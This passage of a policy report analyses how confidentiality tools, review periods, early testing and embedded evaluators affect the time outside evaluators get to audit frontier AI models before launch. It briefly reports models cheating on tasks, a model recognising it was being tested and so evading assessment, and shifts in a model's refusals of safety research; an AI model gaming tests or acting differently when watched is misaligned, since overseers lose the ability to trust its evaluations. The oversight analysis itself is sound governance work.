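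| Enclave test | Model | Slowdown | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Under 5%, cited from elsewhere | About 27 minutes to agree on one computation; servers not timed |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | About 110 times slower than a GPU, mostly from using ordinary processors | Up to 2 minutes to load the model; the rest not timed |
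| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5%, cited from elsewhere | Not reported |

The 5% figure comes from an article by the chip maker Nvidia, and neither pilot that cites it included an independent measurement of the slowdown. The figure is probably about right for one GPU, but the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues list a multi-GPU setup as their next step. The timing of messages between GPUs could also leak information about a model, which the 2024 team said researchers still had to address.

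The Gemini pilot also had gaps in its protection. Google's engineers couldn't rewrite the model to run only on open-source code in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and verified the enclave's signed record, so an evaluator worried about Google reading its questions had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. The pilot was an easy case for the developer because Google's weights stayed on Google's cloud, so it doesn't show whether a developer would load an unreleased flagship model into an enclave on another company's computers.

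CAISI is also interested in these methods and has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. But Trask and colleagues write that the main bottleneck is now the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code, so computing speed may not be what limits these methods.

### How fast the proofs are

Zero-knowledge proofs used to be far too slow for an audit. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days. Even for GPT-2, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured average proving times of 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for the large one, on ordinary processors and with only 16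 tokens of text.

Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Qwen2.5-32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without one. An evaluator could avoid most of this extra time by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Proving one answer in a hundred would add 41% to 50% to the computing time, and the developer could run the proofs on other machines while testing continued.

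Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system is mainly suitable for open models. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. By default, each proof confirms only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

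Both systems first convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to release the converted version too, or the proofs would apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

Another way to save time is to prove only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the whole computation but reveals only the parts that the evaluator picks. The commitment takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the revealed parts include some of the model's weights, so the method keeps less secret than a zero-knowledge proof would.

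### A 20-day audit

The next example shows how much time these tools could save. The audit lasts 20 business days, as in the EU Code, and the division into stages is only illustrative. The third column assumes a perfect tool that eliminates all security negotiations and halves the time to arrange access. The fourth assumes an enclave that saves one day of negotiation, adds two days of set-up and slows the tests by 5%.

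| Stage | Ordinary audit | Perfect tool | Enclave with extra set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree terms and security | 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| Set up access | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adapt tests to the model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Run tests | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Analyse results and retest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 21.25 |

If a confidentiality tool removed the first two stages completely, it would save four days, about a fifth of the audit. The other 15 days would remain, because an evaluator has to adapt, run and interpret the same tests whether or not the model is in an enclave. The actual saving would be smaller, because no confidentiality tool settles the rest of the contract, such as who pays and who may publish.

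The enclave in the fourth column makes the audit slightly longer. The two extra days are a guess, but the total is sensitive to how much the enclave slows the tests. With the fivefold slowdown that Schnabl and colleagues expect from a GPU version, running the tests would take 25 days instead of five, and the whole audit would take 41. The evaluator could avoid this delay by renting five times as many machines, and the delay wouldn't arise if the speed of testing depended on the evaluator's staff rather than its computers.

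Retesting could also take longer than the table suggests. An evaluator that sees a surprising result usually wants to change its code and try again, and in an enclave the developer may have to approve each change. If an evaluator made 40 changes and each approval took 27 minutes, the time the 2024 pilot spent on agreement, the approvals would take 18 hours, more than two working days. The parties could avoid most of this delay by approving a general way of sending questions to the model, but then they would know less about what the code would do.

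Some enclave designs also hide information evaluators need. In the system Schnabl and colleagues built, the audit code returns a single combined score. METR's staff, by contrast, read individual runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to confirm cases of cheating. An evaluator with only a score would miss such cases unless it had planned for them. Designers can avoid this problem, as the Gemini pilot did by letting AVERI's staff decrypt and judge the model's answers.

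Most of the four days that a perfect tool saves needn't delay a launch even without the tool, because the parties can agree terms and arrange access early. Testing the final checkpoint is much harder to do early, and a confidentiality tool doesn't shorten it. The parties can also set up an enclave early, using a dummy model, and a developer that keeps the system in place could reuse it for later releases. If they wait until the model arrives, set-up can use up much of a short testing window. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so two days of set-up would have left only one day for testing.

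An enclave also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will have time to finish an audit. The side that starts the enclave has no special power over it except to switch it off, so a developer that hosts the enclave can end an audit at any time, even though it can't read the test questions.

### Why deeper access may take longer

A developer with a good confidentiality tool might show evaluators more than it does now, which would improve the audit but could also lengthen it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access, and that extra information is worth less in a short audit because evaluators are unlikely to have time to use it. They think an audit at the deepest of their three proposed access levels, which includes white-box access and full internal reports, would probably need more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, they wrote,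 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so evaluators would also have to learn how to use that access.

On this view, solving the secrecy problem would reveal more of the time problem, as in the earlier two-firm example, where a slow tool raised D.

The same paper gives reason to doubt this. More information can help evaluators interpret results sooner, and word probabilities let them take fewer samples. An evaluator who relies on sampling alone has to collect four times as many answers to halve the margin of error. If the model's probabilities show directly how likely it is to choose a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, most of that sampling is unnecessary.

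Access to word probabilities saves the most time on tests with short answers. It reveals little about whether a model can finish a software project that takes a person 20 hours. White-box access might help more with other problems, such as Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, which kept Apollo Research from assessing it. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. Deeper access also seems more likely to improve a 20-day audit than to let auditors do equally good work in 10 days.

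### Proving facts about training before launch week

These tools could save more time by letting evaluators do useful work earlier. For example, a developer usually chooses most of its training data well before it has a final checkpoint. An outside evaluator that could query the data remotely might learn how much it covers virology or hacking, and prepare suitable tests before the model arrived. In the 20-day example, evaluators could then do one or two of the five days of adapting tests in an earlier month.

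A remote query shows what is in the dataset the developer provides, but not whether the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training that could eventually help auditors check this. On models with up to 13 billion parameters, committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest. If the time kept growing in proportion, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half on the same hardware.

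That would be a manageable delay, particularly before launch week. But each proof covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. The results therefore don't show that a developer could prove facts about a whole training run. Even a complete proof would establish only what the model learned from, so an evaluator would still have to test what it can do.

### Letting results from an earlier checkpoint count

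Confidentiality tools can also show how an early checkpoint is related to the released model, and this use is the most likely to take days off the critical path.

The easiest case is when the model has not changed since the audit. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the enclave records the model's hash during the audit, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the model does. The enclave later will not run a model with a different hash, so customers can confirm that they are using the audited model without seeing its weights. Had such a system existed at full scale in November 2025, METR could have checked which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max OpenAI released instead of relying on the company's word. But the developer would also have to run the public product in enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than using one for an audit.

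A developer may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can do the compression itself and sign a statement that the smaller model came from the larger one. The statement doesn't prove that the two behave the same way, because compression can change behaviour. In the team's tests, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though the two also had different limits on text length. An evaluator would therefore need to repeat a sample of its tests on the compressed model.

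Further training is harder to cover than compression. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same preparation step could handle fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on chosen data. The enclave would take the tested checkpoint, run the training code and sign a record of the code, the data and the result. An evaluator could then know that the released model differed from the tested one only by, for instance, a week of training on when to refuse requests. This is possible in principle, but their prototype only compressed a model. Training a frontier model this way would require large clusters of secure GPUs, which haven't yet been shown to work even for ordinary tests.

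| Change after the early test | What current tools can prove | Testing still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The released model is identical | None for the model itself |
| Compression | The released model came from the tested one, shown for a small model | A sample of the earlier tests |
| Fine-tuning on recorded data | Which training took place, in principle | Tests of anything the training could affect |
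| Large amounts of new training | Little that would help an evaluator | Most of the earlier tests |

An evaluator can know exactly how a model was trained without knowing the effects, and even a little fine-tuning can bring out abilities that otherwise stay hidden. An evaluator with a full record of Opus 4.6's training would have known to look for a change in how often it refused safety research, but would have needed new tests to measure that change or find side effects elsewhere. No current tool can prove that two differently trained versions of a model will behave alike, because a model can receive too many different inputs.

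Still, a record of the changes could help an evaluator decide which tests to repeat. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions fail. Evaluators could use a hash or a signed training record to check some of these conditions without exposing the model. For example, an evaluator might report that its biology results hold as long as the developer changes only the model's tone, as shown by the recorded training data. But someone would still have to judge whether data meant to change tone could also affect biology, and a mistake could let a dangerous model through.

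Suppose the evaluator in the 20-day example had finished all its tests on an early checkpoint. If the final model's hash matched the checkpoint's, only the two days of reporting would be left, and the developer could launch without waiting for them. If the developer had fine-tuned the model, and the training record let the evaluator repeat only half its tests, running them would take 2.5 days and analysing them 1.5, four days less than repeating them all. The evaluator would save no time if it couldn't tell which tests it could safely skip.

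The audit itself may lead to changes that make its results out of date. Patricia Paskov of AVERI described this to Huo as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. Early work is still useful because the evaluator has its tests ready and knows what to look for, but it can't replace the later test.

These tools could also encourage developers to start audits sooner. A developer might withhold an early checkpoint for fear of a leak. An enclave would reduce that risk, although the evaluator would still learn that a new model was coming. If the developer then let testing begin a month earlier, the tool would indirectly save far more than four days, as plans for early or continuous auditing also aim to do. However, there is little evidence that concerns about secrecy prevent early testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already given evaluators early checkpoints without enclaves.

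## Fixed review periods and earlier testing as answers to time pressure

Even if confidentiality tools save only a few days of an audit, governments and developers can ease the time pressure by setting rules for how long evaluators get, or by moving the evaluators' work to a time when no launch is waiting for it. The EU, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind have all published plans that include one or both of these measures.

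### How long a review would last under each plan

The oldest figure for evaluation time comes from the safety chapter of the EU Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories promise evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so the figure is a guideline rather than a strict minimum. It applies to both the company's own testers and outside ones.

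The developer decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By launch, it sends the EU's AI Office a report describing, among other things, the access and resources its outside evaluators had. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The office might not learn until three weeks after a launch that testers had only three days. The European Commission could still respond, since from 2 August 2026 it can demand information, get access to models or recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

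In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the plan provision by provision. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a length, and a developer could launch without penalty if CAISI missed it. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

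Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with no fixed review period. It would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly. Under one option, a government agency could find a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation. The penalties could include fines and a ban on launching further models until the developer fixed the problem. A developer that saved days by rushing an evaluation would therefore risk having its next launch blocked.

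In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he compared this body to FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under federal oversight. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

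| | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 business days for most tests | A legal deadline, with no figure | Sufficient time, with no figure | Up to 30 days |
| Start of the period | Not specified | Not specified | No fixed period | When the developer shares the model |
| End of the period | Nothing happens automatically | Developer may launch even if CAISI hasn't finished | No deadline | Not specified |
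| Models covered | Models with "systemic risk" from companies that sign | The most capable models | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by companies with large AI revenue or research budgets | Models above regularly updated benchmark thresholds, possibly including open and foreign ones |
| Power to block a launch | None for evaluators, but the Commission can act later | None | Possible, through an agency or a court | None at first; later, models must pass |

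OpenAI's plan protects the launch date most thoroughly because it sets a deadline, allows no veto and grants permission automatically. It also lets companies redact trade secrets from their public reports, so time may not be OpenAI's only concern. Hassabis explains the hurry more directly. He writes that the field isn't giving itself the time it needs to deal with the technical risks, and that companies are in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

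All three developers' plans would eventually bind their rivals too, which fits the earlier argument that a delay hurts a company less when everyone has to wait. But a company risks little by publishing a proposal, and a rule might burden its rivals more. Anthropic, for example, says it already submits its systems to CAISI and UK AISI before deployment.

### Why a minimum and a maximum have opposite effects

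Hassabis's voluntary scheme would limit reviews to 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 business days, which is about the shortest period the EU Code recommends for most tests. The scheme's maximum would limit how long developers wait, while the Code's minimum would keep evaluators from being rushed.

Suppose three models need 8, 18 and 35 business days of testing. The table compares a strict minimum of 20 business days with a maximum of 21.

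| Testing the model needs | Time under the minimum | Time under the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 20 days | 8 days |
| 18 days | 20 days | 18 days |
| 35 days | 20 days or more | 21 days |

The minimum review period wastes 12 days on the easiest model. The maximum avoids this but ends the hardest model's review after three fifths of the necessary work. That model may have unfamiliar abilities or may recognise tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

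If the review period has a minimum length, a developer can't save time by hurrying the evaluator, so its best way to protect the launch date is to start the evaluation early. If the period has a maximum length instead, the developer has less reason to start early because it knows the longest it could wait. It can shorten that wait by helping the evaluator finish or by agreeing to a narrower set of tests. If the scheme is voluntary, it can also offer the evaluator only a week and still comply.

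Evaluators would also respond differently to a guaranteed period than to a time limit. With 20 guaranteed days, they can follow up a strange result without asking for more time. With a limit of 30 calendar days, they have to choose tests that will probably finish in time, and might drop an important one that may not. The peak in FDA approvals just before a deadline suggests that reviewers respond to such limits.

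A minimum can also become a maximum in practice, because a developer might treat 20 days as sufficient for every model, although the EU Code ties the right amount of time to the risk and to how new the test method is. Neither kind of limit ensures that evaluators can use the days for testing. If an evaluator spends a week waiting for a working interface, that week still counts as testing time under a rule based on calendar days. The EU Code's wording is better in this respect because it describes the work that evaluators need time to complete.

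### Rivals outside the rules

A review period can cost a developer customers if it doesn't apply to the developer's rivals. Each plan leaves gaps of this kind.

The EU Code binds only companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the legal benefits of signing are a strong incentive. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act, but it can prove this another way, perhaps with less outside testing. A developer could also launch elsewhere first and spend the four weeks testing before its European launch. European customers would then wait while customers elsewhere used a less thoroughly tested model.

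Anthropic would exclude companies whose AI revenue is no more than $500 million a year and whose spending on AI research and development is no more than $1 billion. This spares small firms, but a rival below both limits could still have a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on a model's capabilities later, as training such models becomes cheaper.

Hassabis's plan could cover the most models, because it depends on how well a model performs and could include foreign and open models. It would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The United States could stop a foreign company from selling Americans access to its model, and perhaps stop American cloud companies from hosting it, but it couldn't easily stop people from downloading the weights from abroad.

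Open-weight models arguably need the longest reviews, because the developer can't withdraw them if someone later finds a problem. Khan points out that the developer also can't see incidents after others have downloaded the weights, so monitoring can't make up for a rushed review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Obernolte, partly reflects this concern by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

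How much these gaps cost a covered company depends on whether its customers would leave, and the OpenRouter data suggest that most wouldn't within a few weeks. Uncovered rivals may therefore weaken political support for the rule more than they reduce covered companies' sales.

### Releases in small steps

A developer could also avoid reviews by splitting a large improvement into small releases, none of which seems important enough to test. It might do this without meaning to, since AI companies already release new versions every month or two.

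The EU Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already had the full risk assessment. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the old one's, within a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.

The Code seems to let an exempt model become the reference for the next one, provided the developer completes its own full assessment. Suppose each version scores one point higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and the developer considers each increase too small to matter. After ten versions, the score has risen ten points, and no outside evaluator has tested any of those versions. The Code asks developers to leave a wide safety margin, which should make such a sequence harder to justify. A simpler protection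 would be to compare each version with the last one that outsiders tested.

Anthropic's framework has a similar weakness but partly remedies it. A developer would have to publish a system card only for a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had weaker safeguards. The developer would also have to report on all its models at least every six months and discuss material changes since the previous report, so ten small improvements would appear together.

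Hassabis largely avoids the problem by counting every model above certain benchmark thresholds as frontier, however little it improves on the last one. The new body would set these thresholds and update them regularly as AI improves. But a developer whose models stayed above them would need a review for each minor update, which could use up the reviewers' time. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation but doesn't propose any.

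### When reviewers run out of time

Four OpenAI models took the lead on Epoch AI's index between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, an average of one every 44 days. If each of the roughly five frontier developers that Khan counts launched models at that rate, reviewers would face about 41 models a year. A team that spent 30 days on each model, one at a time, could review 12 a year. Two teams could review 24, leaving about 17 without a finished review.

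These numbers are rough, and a rule that covered only major advances would reduce them. But launches also cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, so a reviewer with enough staff for an average month could have been short-staffed then.

Under OpenAI's plan, developers could launch in all 17 unfinished cases. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. OpenAI's wording also excuses a missed deadline for "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". "Other constraints" might cover delays that the developer caused, for example by answering questions slowly.

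The opposite default, holding every model until its review is finished, would delay companies' launches when the government lacked staff. It would also let officials block a product by not finishing the review. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government gatekeeper is a legitimate aim, but thinks OpenAI's plan removes the only firm stop. She suggests a time-limited extension when a review runs late, or funding that grows with the number of evaluations. An extension of perhaps two weeks seems a sensible compromise, and lawmakers could make it longer when the developer caused the delay.

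More money would make extensions less common. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the budget the Associated Press reported. Running the tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, so she expects the main difficulty to be hiring specialists, because AI companies can pay them more.

### Models that change during a review

A review period is hard to enforce if the model keeps changing. For example, a 30-day limit starting at first access would have counted METR's first eight days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though METR had to gather most of its published results after OpenAI warned of a possible bug.

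Suppose a reviewer with a 30-day limit finds a serious fault on day 20, and the developer needs five days to fix it.

| Rule | Days left to test the fix | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The clock keeps running | 5 | 30 days |
| The clock stops during the fix | 10 | 35 days |
| The clock restarts after the fix | 30 | 55 days |

If the review clock keeps running while a developer corrects a fault, the reviewer has to rush the retest. If the clock restarts, an honest developer that makes a small correction could wait almost twice as long as one that argues the fault is harmless, so developers have less reason to fix faults. Pausing the clock is the best of the three options in this example, but someone still has to judge whether ten days are enough for a large change.

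The EU Code is more flexible. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety case must complete a full risk assessment before offering the new version, but it can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. An evaluator could then repeat the tests that the change might affect and keep the other results. The time saved depends on how well the evaluator can predict the effects of a change, as with the signed training records in the previous section.

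### Testing before the final checkpoint

A guaranteed testing period delays a launch less if most of it falls before the model is ready to launch. Suppose an audit takes 20 business days, and the developer's own final checks take five days once the checkpoint is finished.

| Schedule | Days with earlier checkpoints | Days with the final checkpoint | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testing on the final version | 0 | 20 | 15 business days |
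| Most testing on earlier versions | 15 | 5 | None |
| Most testing earlier, then a fix and retest | 15 | 10 | 5 business days |

The early schedule saves 15 business days, or three weeks. If Anthropic loses a net of about $2 million for each day it delays a top model, as estimated earlier, the time saved would be worth roughly $40 million. The early schedule also suggests a compromise between a minimum and a maximum review time. A rule could guarantee evaluators 20 business days in total but limit how long their work on the final checkpoint can delay the launch, with an extension if they find something serious.

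The EU Code already requires some testing during development. Signatories choose trigger points, such as a set amount of training computation or a new stage of development, and run lighter evaluations when a model reaches them. If the results are worrying, the developer can bring forward a full assessment. However, these early tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, and the developer can run them without outsiders.

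Early testing may also catch dangers that a pre-launch test would catch too late. A developer's staff can use a powerful model internally for months before customers get it, and someone can steal it during that time. OpenAI gives a related reason for wider assessments in its blueprint, warning that evaluations tied to deployment may not show governments how capabilities develop over time.

However, testing an early checkpoint can give false reassurance. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment, and developers often make such changes late. An evaluator who finds no dangerous hacking ability in March might find it in April, once the model can run software by itself. Evaluators therefore still need the five days with the final checkpoint, and a developer that regularly makes large late changes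 will save less time by testing early.

### Audits that follow the calendar

Some plans schedule part of the auditing by calendar date instead of by launch. The auditor examines how the company manages risk across all its models, and can continue while the company releases and retires individual models.

| Plan | How often | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yearly audits, plus periodic technical assessments | Compliance with safety rules; internal use of models, security and progress towards AI that improves itself |
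| Anthropic | Regularly, with a new risk report at least every six months | The unredacted report, system cards and most capable models |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audits | Whether the company follows its own safety framework |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a large developer's first audit would be due a year after the law passed or 90 days after the company became large enough to qualify, whichever came later. The bill also provides for licensed organisations to assess whether the very largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and precautions are adequate. Those developers are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

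A company can pass a compliance audit by following its own framework, even if that framework is too weak. Khan similarly objects that the yearly audit in OpenAI's plan would not check whether the company had left important facts out of its public reports or redacted too much.

Company-level audits also miss individual models. OpenAI has recently released a new leading model every 44 days, a pace that would produce about four in six months and eight in a year. An auditor who comes once a year might never test a model that launched in February and had a successor by April. Brundage and colleagues deal with this partly by withdrawing a finding when its stated conditions no longer hold, and their highest level of audit is continuous.

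A calendar audit is therefore most useful if it shortens the test at each launch. An auditor who already understands a company's safeguards and training methods won't need to spend the first week of a three-week test learning about them. However, Khan notes that hardly any qualified auditors exist. She thinks that with so few frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up than a market of private auditors, and harder for the companies to influence because they wouldn't be paying it.

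### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators take earlier testing further by working within a developer's operations over a long period. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could prepare tests while the model was still in training, and would know about late changes without waiting for the developer to report them.

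OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire is the most concrete arrangement of this kind so far. Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. METR worked with the company on its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, but may not have had staff embedded there. The companies that signed Trump's accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, though external auditors aren't necessarily embedded. It is too early to tell whether any of these arrangements has shortened pre-launch testing.

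An evaluator who works inside a company for a year may find it harder to remain independent. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An embedded evaluator could be financially separate but still rely on the company for accounts, computers and building access, and on employees who were willing to talk. OpenAI's staff may be warier of talking since the company dismissed three of their colleagues that autumn. Two of the three say they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

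A developer reveals much more to embedded evaluators than to testers with black-box access. Two testers who have black-box access for eight days spend 16 person-days with a model. Two embedded evaluators who work 220 days a year spend 440, and they can see plans and methods that they could not see through an API. If the same organisation sends staff to OpenAI and Anthropic, each company also has to trust it not to carry ideas to the other.

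Developers can manage some of this risk. Under the EU Code, anyone who might get access to unreleased model weights, or to the systems that control them, needs a background check. The check takes time, but a company has to do it only once for each embedded evaluator and can do it well before a launch. Anthropic proposes barring evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, but otherwise leaving them mostly free to publish their concerns. Such rules protect documents better than knowledge, because an evaluator who has learned how one company trains its models will still know it when working at another.

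In the earlier two-firm example, embedding evaluators reduces the competitive loss D but raises the secrecy cost s. With a benefit b of 4, s of 3 and D of 10, the firm skipped the audit, and it would have done so even with s at 0. Suppose embedding reduces D to 0 but doubles s to 6. The firm still refuses, because 6 is greater than 4, but a confidentiality tool that brings s back to 3 would change its decision. Confidentiality tools may therefore matter most for audits that don't delay a launch. Embedding should also increase b, since evaluators can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. If b rose to 7, the firm would accept the audit without any tool.

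Secure enclaves could protect some of the material embedded evaluators work with, such as model weights and training data. The EU Code already lists such hardware as one way to protect unreleased weights while a model is running. But an enclave can't protect what evaluators learn from reading internal reports or talking to engineers, and access to those reports and conversations is among the main reasons to embed evaluators in the company.
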